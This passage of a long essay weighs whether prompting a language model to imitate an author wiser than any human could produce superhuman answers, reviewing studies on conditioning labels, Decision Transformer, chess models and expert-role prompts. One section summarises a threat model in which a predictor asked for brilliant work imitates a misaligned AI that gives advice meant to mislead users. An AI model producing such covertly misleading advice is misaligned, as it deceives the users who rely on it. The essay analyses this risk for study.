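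In similar runs on maths and code alone, the labelled model did about as well as an ordinary one when its prompt had no label. So the labels seem to have let the researchers choose which part of the model's ability it used, rather than making it more capable in general. The highest label didn't always work best, perhaps because the grades also covered things like writing style. Critiques of one or two sentences beat the five labels by 2.6 points on average. With critiques, a user describes the desired text in ordinary language, which is closer to what Sutskever had in mind. But the grades and critiques came from a post-trained model, so some of the improvement may depend on judgements that prediction alone didn't produce.

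Labels can also make a model worse at inferring hidden properties of a text. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse at this when the prompt was short, though they caught up when it was longer. A model that is always given these properties gets less practice at inferring them. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that detailed labels sped up training, so that a model trained on 60 billion tokens matched one trained on 100 billion without labels, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Some developers already use labels at scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that a large open model was pretrained with the type, language, subject and source of each text placed before it.

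### The premises of Sutskever's argument

Sutskever's first premise was that a model that predicts text well enough has inferred the traits of the people who wrote it. The chess model is good evidence for this, because it inferred players' skill without being given that information and used the result to choose its moves. But the evidence covers only a few traits, and distinguishing strong players from weak ones is far less than deducing a person's thoughts and ways of working, which Sutskever also expected a model to do.

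The second premise, that a prompt can combine traits in a way that no real author does, is less trivial than it first seemed. A description of a wise expert helps only if the model treats it as evidence that the following text is wise. Even a very unusual prompt can be informative in theory, because the inference depends on how much likelier one kind of author is to write it than another. But a real model has to estimate that ratio from its training text, which provides little evidence when hardly anyone has written anything similar.

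Some evidence supports the third premise, that the model can work out what such a person would write, for new mixtures. The skill vector made the model play better in random positions that it otherwise treated as the work of weak players, and an invented trivia site improved answers much as a real one did. Both improvements drew on abilities already common in the training text.

Conditioning alone does not support the fourth premise, that the result can be better than what any real author would have written. A prompt only changes how much weight each author gets in the average, so at temperature 1 a perfect predictor can at most equal the best author on each question. Sutskever's imaginary person wrote none of the text and so has no weight in that average. The model could give such a person weight only if it had learned how traits affect writing in general and could apply that beyond the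 range of the writers in its training data.

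## Asking for an expert better than any real author

Sutskever's imaginary person could have a new mixture of real people's traits, or could have a trait stronger than anyone's. A great chemist who is also a great lawyer would be a mixture. To imitate this person, a model trained on the work of great chemists and great lawyers only needs the two skills to work together much as they do apart.

A prompt that asks for a better chemist than any who has ever written is harder to answer. Suppose chemists at skill levels 1 to 5 get 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of problems wrong. A straight line through these figures implies an error rate of zero at level 6 and minus 10 per cent at level 7, which is impossible. A curve that passes through the same five points and then levels off fits the data just as well, but it implies that a level 7 chemist is no better than a level 5 one.

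Requests for an expert wiser than any real author are hard to test on ordinary text because wisdom has no agreed scale. Games do have scores, and researchers have trained models to aim for whatever score a user requests.

### Requesting a score

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer on records of games. For each step, a record gave the points the player scored in the rest of the game, what the screen showed and what the player did. The model learned to predict the player's action from the other two. A user then enters the score they want. The model chooses an action, the program subtracts any points that action earns from the requested score, and the process repeats. The requested score works like a prompt that describes how good the author is.

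For four Atari games, the training data were 500,000 steps of play by another program that was still learning. Across all their tasks, including some with simulated robots, Chen and colleagues found that the model's scores were closely correlated with the scores they requested. In Pong, the two matched almost perfectly. In Seaquest, a submarine game, they could request a higher score than any in the data, and they concluded that the model is "sometimes capable of extrapolation".

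This supports Sutskever's idea fairly directly, but the model played very weakly. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a professional gamer scores 100, the model averaged 2.5 in Seaquest. A similar model trained without the scores averaged 2.1.

A game's total score is also a sum over many moments, so a model that joins one game's good start to another's good finish can beat both totals without making a new move. Researchers call this stitching. *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) distinguishes it from finding a better action for a given situation than any in the data, and reports that Decision Transformer did poorly in a simple test of this second ability. The Seaquest result could therefore come from recombining good stretches of play, as with the chemist-lawyer, rather than from extending a skill.

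A model can also far surpass its source just by imitating the source's occasional successes. In another of Chen and colleagues' tasks, a player has to pick up a key in one room to open a door two rooms later. Random play succeeded 3.1 per cent of the time. A model trained on 10,000 random games and asked for success succeeded 94.6 per cent of the time, but a model that simply imitated the successful games did about as well, at 95.1 per cent.

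### When a request has an answer in the data

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out what a perfect predictor would do with such a request. Let s be the situation, a an action and g the requested total. Then

P(a | s, g) = P(a | s) × P(g | s, a) / P(g | s)

This is Bayes' rule again, which we used earlier to infer which kind of author probably wrote a prompt. It makes an action more likely if games that included it often ended with the requested total. If no game in the data reached that total from that situation, P(g | s, a) and P(g | s) are both zero, and the formula gives 0/0. The data then don't favour any action, and a real model's choice depends on how its network happens to generalise.

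Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that a request works under three conditions:

1. From every starting position, at least a share α of the games in the data achieved the requested score.
2. The game is almost free of chance. An action in a given situation always has the same result, except with a probability of at most ε.
3. The request falls by the number of points scored at each step.

With unlimited data, the shortfall is then limited:

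requested score − average score achieved ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where H is the number of steps, each worth at most one point. Take a game of ten steps in which chance intervenes once in a thousand times. If a tenth of the recorded games achieved the requested score, the model falls at most 1.2 points short on average. If only one game in a hundred did, the limit is 10.2 points. The whole game is worth only 10, so the guarantee is empty. If no game did, α is zero and the theorem doesn't apply.

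In a game without chance, ε is zero and so is the shortfall, however rare the good games were. A model could then learn to play perfectly from mostly terrible players, provided a few of their games were perfect. This can still fail with limited data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game in which the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the game's length, because good games are so rare.

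They also show that such models can't stitch in general, even with unlimited data. If travellers from town A who reach a certain junction always take the wrong road, and travellers from town B take the right road there, their records together contain every step of a good route from A. But no traveller from A reaches a good destination, so a request for a good result from A matches nothing in the data.

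Giving a model a new target at every step can help. Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a network of points, and then at each point had it aim for the best result it predicted was possible from there. The model found the shortest routes, though it did so by joining steps that the walks already contained.

### When luck looks like skill

Asking a model for an excellent result can lead it to make a worse choice when results depend on chance. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, half the players take a guaranteed £99, and the other half take a ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £100. Only players with tickets ever end up with £100, so a model trained on these players' choices and asked for £100 always takes the ticket and makes £1 on average.

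Asking for £99 would solve that problem, but sometimes no request works. Suppose 10 per cent of players choose a move that wins 90 per cent of the time, and the rest choose one that wins 10 per cent of the time. Then 9 per cent of all players win with the better move, and another 9 per cent win by luck with the worse one. A model asked to win therefore chooses each move half the time and wins 50 per cent of its games. That is much better than the players' average of 18 per cent, but always choosing the better move would win 90 per cent.

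Text about successful people poses the same difficulty. Some very rich investors are shrewd, while others made reckless bets that happened to pay off. A prompt that asks for the most successful investor in history selects for both, and a more extreme request may bring out more recklessness instead of more skill. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states the general rule that requests for high scores favour actions that might turn out extremely well over those that turn out best on average.

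*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) proposes a remedy that sorts recorded games into groups, in a way meant to ignore chance, and has the user request a group's average score instead of a single game's. In new test games that involved chance, this worked far better than ordinary requests. A similar method for text would require knowing how an author's decisions usually turn out, but most authors make their big decisions only once.

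### Asking for more than the data contain

Later work mostly treats it as risky to request better performance than the data contains. Nguyen, Zheng and Grover (2022), in *Reliable Conditioning of Behavioral Cloning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that such requests can make a model perform significantly worse. They improved results by giving the best games more weight in training and by encouraging the model to stay close to recorded behaviour when a request goes beyond the data, so that in effect it responds to an impossible request with the best play on record.

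*Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (2022) reports a more favourable result. It compared a model's three best attempts at each game with the best attempt in the training data, and the model scored significantly higher in a number of games. The comparison uses only the model's best attempts, so it doesn't show how well the model usually plays. The scores are again totals, so the improvement could come from stitching.

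According to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), users still generally set the first request above the highest theoretically possible score, because this nudges the model towards better play. No player could achieve such a score, so the request amounts to "play as well as you can". *Target Return Optimizer for Multi-Game Decision Transformer* (2025) instead calculates a suitable request from expert play in the data, but acknowledges that some tasks may have no expert play to use.

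Asking a model "What would a person of great insight do?" may work in the same way. It could get a better answer than a plain question, even if the model has no representation of what such a person is like.

### Asking chess models for strength

Chess is closer to ordinary text, because the data come from people and the ratings describe the players instead of a single result. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a model called Allie on 91 million human games labelled with both players' ratings. They set it to a rating of 2500, roughly grandmaster level, and had it always play its most likely move. Against people rated 2500, it performed at only about 2260. The data included players that strong, so a model can fall well short of the skill requested even when some people in its data have that skill.

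Allie reached 2528 when the researchers added a program that looked ahead, using Allie's own predictions of the players' moves and of who would win. Allie had learned to make these predictions entirely from human games. A strong player often finds a move by calculating several moves ahead, but without the added program, Allie had to predict the result of that calculation in one step. A wise person's conclusions may also depend on long thought. If so, a model couldn't reach them just by identifying what kind of person it is predicting.

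*Chessformer* (2026) describes a newer design that can accept ratings far above any human's. The design represents each rating as a blend of two learned settings, a weak one at 0 and an "engine-level" one at 5000. The strongest people are rated about 3000. A user could enter 4000, but the model can't learn from human games how a player with that rating would move.

Badanin (2026), in *CHSM8*, tested Maia-3, a model with this design, against Stockfish. When Maia-3 was set to play at a rating of 2800, its measured rating was about 2270. The measured rating is on a scale calibrated to Stockfish, not to human players, so the gap doesn't measure exactly how far the model fell short.

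Badanin's own model takes requests in ordinary language. Badanin trained it on the games of players rated at least 2200, along with descriptions of their style written by a language model. When the prompt told it to castle queenside and attack with its pawns, it castled queenside in 89 per cent of games, up from 13 per cent. But prompts that asked for strong or weak play had no effect on its strength. Badanin's explanation is that the training data included only strong players, so the model had no weak ones to compare them with. A request for unusual wisdom probably also works only if the training text lets the model tell wiser authors from less wise ones.

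*Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for optimism. It studied Maia-2, an earlier model that imitates chess players of any chosen rating, using more than a million positions in which the model blundered at the lowest setting but found the best move at higher ones. Simple classifiers could identify 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the model's internal activations with about 96 per cent accuracy at every rating. So the model still represented the threats when it was playing like a beginner.

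Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer, which turns its internal state into a move. At the lowest settings, the share of best moves rose from 14 to 83 per cent. A model's internal state may therefore contain a much better answer than the ordinary one it gives. But the researchers picked positions where the model already found the best move at its highest setting, and trained the layer to choose that move. They recovered the model's imitation of a strong human, but did not get it to imitate anyone stronger.

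### When the likeliest author is an AI

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023), which appeared two months before Sutskever's conversation with Patel, considers how far careful prompts could take a very accurate predictor. It compares a language model to a system that predicts what a camera will show. The "camera" is the whole process by which events in the world lead to text and some of that text ends up in the training data. The model takes a prompt as text that has appeared, infers what kind of world would produce it, and predicts the text that follows.

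A user can therefore specify only what the text contains, not what is true. If a prompt describes its author as wise, that establishes only that someone wrote the description, and what the model infers from it depends on the model's other information. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a text reporting that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, while one with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there has been an earthquake.

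Such a predictor isn't limited to people described in its training data. It could describe the work of a scientist who never existed, or take the start of a research project and predict the report written a year later. But on this account it can't go beyond what some conceivable human could write. If the prompt calls for something better than that, the most likely author may be an AI, in which case the model will predict what an AI would write.

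Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose AI systems write 1 per cent of the texts on a subject, and that one in a thousand of their texts is as brilliant as the prompt implies, compared with one in a million human texts. Then

P(AI | brilliant) = (0.01 × 0.001) / (0.01 × 0.001 + 0.99 × 0.000001) ≈ 0.91

The model should assign a 91 per cent probability to the author being an AI, although people wrote nearly everything on the subject. If people and AI systems were equally likely to write something that good, the probability would stay at 1 per cent.

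Hubinger and colleagues consider this dangerous because the AI that the model predicts might have goals that conflict with people's. A faithful prediction would then include whatever that AI would write to further its goals, such as advice that looks helpful but is meant to mislead. The user, who asked only for excellent work, may have no idea this has happened. This matters even if the predictor isn't superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues point out that you probably shouldn't trust a person doing their best to imitate a malign superintelligence, and the same goes for an AI of human ability.

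They recommend prompts that make a human author more likely, and aim only for "slightly superhuman" results. One idea is to have the model predict the outcome of a long research effort in an imagined world. The advantage would come from getting years of good human work quickly, so the model wouldn't need to imagine anyone wiser than real people.

The argument assumes that a language model reasons about where its text came from. Hubinger and colleagues list this as one of several possibilities, another being that the model is a loose collection of rules of thumb, and they are less sure that it describes models after post-training. If the assumption is right, Sutskever's method has a problem, because a prompt that merely says the author is brilliant is weak evidence of brilliance, and one that contains proof of superhuman brilliance suggests that the author is an AI.

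### How wisdom sounds

The request can also fail, as a sceptic would expect, if the model gives an ordinary author's idea of wisdom. It might write the calm, quotable advice found in novels and self-help books, which sounds wise but contains only conclusions that such an author could have reached.

A defender of Sutskever can reply that a sufficiently good predictor would distinguish wise writing from writing that only sounds wise. The training data also contain the work of people with exceptional judgement, and a model that predicts platitudes in their place will be less accurate. Training therefore rewards a model for learning what such people conclude and for recognising their writing.

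The reply works only where real wise text exists. Two models could make identical predictions on every document ever written, yet respond differently when asked to write as someone wiser than any real author. One might reason its way to a new conclusion, while the other writes like a self-help book. Their losses would be equal, because no document shows what such an author would write.

Better prediction does not always favour the first model either. If texts that introduce the wisest person who ever lived are nearly always fiction, a better predictor will be better at recognising them as fiction. A prompt that looks like real work, such as the opening of a judgment in a difficult legal case, should avoid some of this trouble because a novelist is less likely to have written it. But a user who writes such a prompt is no longer asking for anyone better than the best judges in the data.

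### What Sutskever said in 2025

If the training data fits both of those models equally well, the outcome depends on how a network generalises to cases it hasn't seen. Sutskever was pessimistic about this in his second interview with Patel, in November 2025. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he said, and he called the problem fundamental. His example was a model that fixes a bug in a program by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first.

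He also compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He and Patel agreed that the second would have the better career, and Sutskever said that models are like the first student, only more so. He said that a teenager has seen a tiny fraction as much data as a model and knows much less, but knows it more deeply. He suggested that when a model makes a mistake, it might be because its original training text happened to give that case less support.

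That last suggestion is a problem for the method he proposed in 2023, because a person with far greater mental ability than anyone alive has almost no support in the text. Sutskever also said in 2023 that a model could deduce people's thoughts and feelings from predicting their words. In 2025 he was less certain about part of this. He described a man who lost his emotions after brain damage. The man could still talk well and solve puzzles, but he took hours to choose his socks and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever took this to mean that emotions help people sense whether a decision is good. Wisdom surely depends a good deal on that sense. When Patel asked whether models get such a sense from predicting text, Sutskever said that they could, but that it was "not 100% obvious".

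The two interviews don't strictly contradict each other. In 2023 Sutskever said the method would work if the underlying network was "smart enough", and in 2025 he was talking about the models of the day, which newer ones have since overtaken. He also thought some of the 2025 models' odd failures might come not from predicting text but from reinforcement learning, which can make a model too narrowly focused. He believed machines could learn to generalise better, since people show that it is possible.

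Still, his later remarks weaken his third premise, that the model can work out what such a person would write. The premise requires especially demanding generalisation, and he no longer thought models were good even at the everyday kind. His remarks weaken the premise less for the chemist who is also a lawyer, because the training text covers both chemistry and law well.

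## What expert-role prompts do to accuracy

The everyday version of Sutskever's method is a role prompt, an instruction to answer as a given kind of person, such as "You are an expert in physics". People mostly use role prompts with tuned assistants (models that have had post-training), so researchers have measured their effects on those models. Researchers were enthusiastic in the first reports but much less so in later ones.

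### The reports of 2023

*ExpertPrompting* (2023) introduced a method in which a language model imagines a distinguished expert suited to the request, then answers as that expert. According to *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024), the claim that this method drastically improved answers rested on a comparison in which it gave the better answer 48.5 per cent of the time. The replication instead measured accuracy on reasoning tests and found an average gain of 1 per cent, which could easily be due to chance.

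*In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (2023) reported that models told to be experts in a question's subject did better than models told to be experts in something else. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) points out that the study did not test models without a role, so the difference may have arisen because the right role helped or because the wrong one hurt.

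*Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting* (2023) reported the most striking gains. When ChatGPT played an excellent maths teacher, its accuracy on AQuA, a test of algebra word problems, rose from 53.5 to 63.8 per cent. On a puzzle about joining the last letters of several words, a teacher role raised its accuracy from 23.8 to 84.2 per cent. The researchers argued that accuracy rose because the role prompted the model to write a chain of thought. On the letter puzzle, ChatGPT normally gave an answer without any reasoning, and just telling it to think step by step raised its score to 53.2 per cent.

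In another test, ChatGPT had to work out which way up a coin was after a series of flips. The prompt told the model that it was the coin, not an expert, and accuracy rose from 55.2 to 89.4 per cent. The plain instruction to think step by step did better still, at 98.8 per cent. A coin has no expertise to imitate, so the gain probably came from writing out the steps. That can't explain every gain from role prompts, because ChatGPT already wrote out its steps on AQuA and the plain instruction barely helped there.

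In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) tested 162 roles on tuned open models, using 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. No role significantly improved accuracy over using no role, and some reduced it. Roles that matched the subject, such as a lawyer for law questions, beat roles that didn't by only about 0.4 percentage points.

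Using the known answers to pick the best role for each question did raise accuracy significantly. None of the methods Zheng and colleagues tried for predicting that role came close to the same accuracy, and most were little better than picking a role at random. I suspect that much of the gain from picking the best role is luck. If each role had a 2 per cent chance of leading a model to the right answer, and the roles acted independently, at least one of the 162 would succeed 96 per cent of the time.

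### Experts, names and favourite colours

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested nine tuned open models on 27 tasks covering factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, with 21,575 questions in all. Some expert roles stayed the same for a whole task. A language model wrote the others separately for each question, at three levels of detail, such as an expert in history, in ancient history or in Minoan civilisation.

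Expert roles were harmless or helpful on 78 to 100 per cent of tasks, depending on the model and the type of role, but these figures include every task on which the role made no significant difference. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B did particularly well with roles at the middle level of detail, improving on ten of the 27 tasks and getting worse on none. Google's Gemma-2-27B, given the most specific roles, improved on three tasks and got worse on six. Across all the models, roles written for the particular question produced a small average gain, while fixed roles such as "expert in biology" produced no statistically significant gain.

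The researchers also gave the models details that should make no difference, such as "Your name is Gustavo" or "Your favorite color is green". They tried twelve names and six colours, and recorded the worst result from each set. Some scores fell by almost 30 percentage points. These worst cases overstate the effect of a typical name or colour, but names and colours also lowered accuracy on average. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

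This complicates every comparison between an expert role and no role. If mentioning a favourite colour can change a score, then a change after adding an expert role may come from the extra sentence rather than from what it says about expertise.

Stated education is a better test of whether a model responds to the competence of the person described, because the levels have a natural order. Luz de Araujo and colleagues used six, from "uneducated" to graduate level, and compared the order of the resulting scores with the order of the levels:

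τ = (pairs in the expected order − pairs in the reverse order) / all pairs

Six levels make 15 pairs. If 12 are in the expected order and 3 are reversed, τ is 0.6. A τ of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

For the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy rose with the education level of the assigned role on 51 to 88 per cent of tasks. The smaller models and all the Qwen models mostly showed no significant relationship. On average, each extra level of education added 0.7 points to accuracy, or about 3.5 points from the bottom of the scale to the top. The graduate-level role didn't fit the pattern, which weakens the case that the trend continues upwards.

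### When a role lowers the score

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found that giving models expert roles made them worse at recalling facts. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6 per cent with no role to 68.0 with a short role description and 66.3 with a long one.

On open-ended tasks, which another language model marked out of 10, long expert roles raised scores for writing and role-play and added 0.65 points for extracting information from a text, but lowered the coding score by 0.65 points. On a test of attempts to trick a model into complying with harmful requests, the role of a "safety monitor" raised the share it refused from 53.2 to 70.9 per cent.

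Hu and colleagues attribute this to the stage of training at which a model learns each skill. It learns facts by predicting text, and learns to follow instructions, keep to a format and refuse harmful requests in post-training. A role prompt is another instruction, so it strengthens the habits from post-training but may interfere with recalling facts. Longer roles had larger effects in both directions, as this explanation predicts. In one example, a model with no role correctly calculated that two dice total at least 3 with probability 35/36. When told to act as a maths expert, the same model counted nine ways to roll less than 3, when there is only one.

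The explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test the mechanism directly, and they seem to have sorted the tasks after seeing the results. They count reasoning among the skills that depend on format, where roles helped, and mathematics among those that depend on pretraining, where roles hurt.

The size of the loss also varied enormously between models. These are percentages of correct answers on MMLU:

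| Model | No role | Matching expert | Average of 12 roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7 | 69.0 | 66.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8 | 58.4 | 58.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4 | 46.3 | 49.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 53.1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 52.6 | 34.4 | 35.1 |

Llama-3.1-8B's score in social science fell from 77.3 to 21.8 per cent. The questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25 per cent. A score below that suggests a problem other than lost knowledge, perhaps that the model stopped giving its answers in a format the scoring program could read. Some of the drops in the table may therefore have little to do with knowledge.

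The two R1 models learned from the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. On the open-ended tasks, all the roles tended to raise the models' scores in reasoning, coding and science, and an expert role that matched the subject did no better than a random role. Hu and colleagues suggest that any long, structured prompt triggers the reasoning these models learned in training. If so, the gain came from the extra text rather than the expertise. On MMLU, both models still scored worse with a role.

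### A favourable result from October 2026

Khan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, reached a more positive conclusion. They tested 20 models on seven sets of questions, using prompts that assigned an expert role and told the model to think step by step. In about two-thirds of cases, the role prompts beat the better of two plain prompts, one of which also asked for step-by-step thinking.

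However, the researchers tried several role prompts for each model and test, and reported only the best. For most of the open models, they tried two roles, each in three positions in the prompt. If these six role prompts and the two plain prompts were equally good, and their scores differed only by chance, a role prompt would score highest three times out of four, so scoring highest two-thirds of the time is no evidence that roles help.

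A few of the gains are too large to be due to chance. Gemma3-12B's score on the algebra problems rose from 23.2 to 67.3 per cent with a role. But these questions have five options, so its original score was barely above guessing. An older and smaller Gemma model got more than half of them right without a role, so the role may mainly have changed how Gemma3-12B presented its answers. On a science test for schoolchildren, its score fell from 85.4 to 51.4 per cent with a role.

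A smaller experiment in the study is more convincing. With six models and three tests, Khan and colleagues removed the word "expert" from the role or replaced it with "top" or "amateur". Any change was likely to lower scores somewhat, because they started from the prompts that had scored best on the same questions. The differences were often small, but "amateur" scored lowest of the three in 17 of 18 comparisons.

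### Answers that sound more expert

Multiple-choice tests miss much of what people want from an expert. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, used 1,140 open questions and 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question with no role, with a general expert role, and with more detailed roles chosen by two automatic methods. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then marked the answers out of 5 for six qualities, without being told which prompt had produced them. The better of the two automatic methods compares with no role as follows:

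| Quality | No role | Chosen expert role |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Relevance | 4.75 | 4.78 |
| Safety | 4.69 | 4.81 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Being up to date | 3.95 | 3.91 |
| Average | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The answers became longer and more cautious and used more technical terms, but they did not become more accurate. Xiao and colleagues conclude that roles change the character of answers more than their quality. Even the gain in depth is uncertain, because AI judges may mistake length and jargon for expertise.

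Expert roles did slightly better when someone wanted advice, such as what to do about chest pain, and slightly worse when they wanted an explanation, such as how interest rates affect inflation. The kind of advice may matter too. *The Persona Paradox* (2026) reports that medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 per cent on critical-care tasks but lowered it by similar amounts in primary care.

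### What this means for the wise-expert argument

This is fairly strong evidence against relying on a role prompt to make an assistant's answers more accurate. The average effect is close to zero and varies between models, and nobody can reliably predict when a role prompt will help. A role can still be useful for setting the tone of an answer or making it more cautious.

Sutskever's claim is harder to judge from these results, because it was about models that predict text. Post-training rewards good answers, so an assistant may already answer about as well as it can before anyone mentions an expert. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers some support for this. It compared a model's internal activations when it played different roles, and found that the default assistant was close to roles such as consultant and analyst, and far from hermits, ghosts and whales. Asking such a model to be an expert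 consultant therefore doesn't change its activations very much.

The starting point matters, as the earlier example of experts who are right 90 per cent of the time and others who are right 40 per cent can show. Suppose that post-training raises the experts' weight from 5 to 95 per cent, and that an expert role is ten times as likely to introduce an expert's answer as anyone else's. An amateur role does the reverse. The model's accuracy is then:

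| | No role | Expert role | Amateur role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 42.5% | 57.2% | 40.3% |
| Tuned assistant | 87.5% | 89.7% | 72.8% |

The assistant gains only about two points from the expert role, but loses almost 15 with the amateur one.

Telling a tuned model to play a weak pupil often lowers its accuracy much more than telling it to play a strong one raises it. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) had seven tuned models answer school maths problems with no role, as a strong pupil and as a weak pupil. Llama-3.1-8B got 75 per cent right with no role, 78 as the strong pupil and 46 as the weak one. For GPT-4o, the figures were 98, 97 and 79. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, got 99 per cent right all three ways, though it wrote hesitantly as the weak pupil.

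This is the strongest evidence that assistants already answer near their best, but it has weaknesses. Some of the models had almost no room to improve on such easy problems. The weak-pupil prompt also included an instruction to make realistic mistakes, so a lower score may only reflect that instruction. Senthil Kumar and colleagues first tried describing an above-average or below-average pupil in a single sentence, which made no difference to the answers.

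Post-training may also make a model less able to take on a role. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) had base models and tuned versions of the same models continue real conversations as one of the participants. The base models they highlight scored 0.95 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means the generated text is statistically indistinguishable from the human text. The tuned versions scored substantially lower. They argue that post-training fixes one personality regardless of the prompt, which in the earlier formula means that nearly all of P(a | x) goes to the assistant. If so, testing a tuned model reveals little about how well a base model can identify an author and write accordingly. However, the study measured likeness to human conversation, and a model could score well on that without answering any hard questions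 correctly.

So a null result on assistants neither refutes nor supports the claim about base models. Defenders of the claim can't attribute every disappointing result to post-training unless they also say what they expect a base model to do. Researchers also asked only for mathematicians, doctors and good pupils, who exist in large numbers, and not for anyone wiser than the people who wrote the training text.

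### An experiment that would test the claim

A direct test would give a base model and its tuned version the same difficult questions, with definite answers that became known only after both models' training ended. Each question would appear in several short documents that differ only in their implied author: nobody in particular, a student, a working specialist, one of the best specialists alive, and someone with greater insight than any of them. Human specialists would answer the same questions for comparison.

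The studies above suggest several precautions. Each document should be the same length, and some should contain irrelevant details to show how much adding any sentence matters. The researchers should choose their wording on one set of questions and report results on another. They should also measure the probability that the model gives to each possible answer, so that a change of format isn't mistaken for a change in knowledge. They would need more than 1,000 questions, because a score of about 70 per cent on 1,000 questions has a standard error of 1.4 points, which is too large to detect the small effects that most of these studies found.

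If the base model improved as the implied author got better, while the tuned version stayed flat, post-training would explain the null results. Gao and colleagues improved a base model's answers with an invented trivia website, which suggests that this could happen. To support Sutskever's larger claim, the base model would have to do better as the imaginary person than as one of the best living specialists, and better than the real specialists did. If it levelled off or got worse when the implied author changed from the specialist to the imaginary person, that would favour the sceptics, who expect the model to produce only an ordinary author's idea of wisdom.

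Even if the first experiment succeeded, we couldn't be sure the model had surpassed the writers it learned from, because nobody knows exactly who wrote a large model's training text or how good the best of them were. A second experiment could remove this doubt by training a model from scratch on answers from people of measured ability, with a description of the writer's ability before each answer. The researchers would leave out the ablest writers' answers, then ask the model for an answer by someone of that ability. They could compare the model's answers with the ones they left out.

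That experiment would need two controls. One is a model trained with the descriptions shuffled, to check that their meaning matters. The other is the original model, prompted to write like the most skilled writers in its training data and sampled at a low temperature, to rule out a gain that comes only from averaging out errors. Prompting the original model with the description of the missing writers would have to outperform both controls.

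## Whether errors build up when a predictor writes at length

Most of the evidence so far concerns short answers, such as a chess move or a choice between four options. A person of great insight would often need to write several pages. A predictor writing at that length has to build on its own output, including its mistakes, something it never does in training.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that this dooms the whole approach. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, he let e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

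P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1 per cent, a 100-token answer has a 37 per cent chance of being correct, and a 1,000-token answer has a chance of about 0.004 per cent. LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" on his slide. He had shown a similar slide in March 2023, and he repeated the claim in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

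### What the formula assumes

The formula applies to people as well as to language models. A person who made an irreversible mistake in 1 per cent of steps would do as badly over 1,000 steps as a model with the same error rate. If a model's rate were half that, it would complete 61 per cent of 100-step tasks, while the person would complete 37 per cent, and its relative advantage would grow with the length of the task. So the formula alone gives no reason to think that models must stay below human level.

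Writing one token at a time isn't a handicap in principle either. The probability of any text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂)

A predictor with exactly the right probabilities at each step would therefore produce any given book as often as people write it. LeCun's argument is about predictors whose probabilities are slightly wrong.

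Even then, a lot depends on how small e is. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the length H at which a model with accuracy p per step still succeeds with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A predictor with 99 per cent accuracy per step has a 50 per cent chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693 steps, and at 99.99 per cent, 6,931. Improving from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would hardly change the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times as long.

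The formula also assumes that errors are independent and that every error is fatal. LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Yann Lecun*). Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but asks whether real systems meet these conditions, especially when something checks their work.

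Many errors are harmless. If a model writes "large" where "big" would have been better, the rest of the answer can go on as before. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, cite a measurement that only about 9 per cent of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context. They treat these as the key tokens and give them their own error rate:

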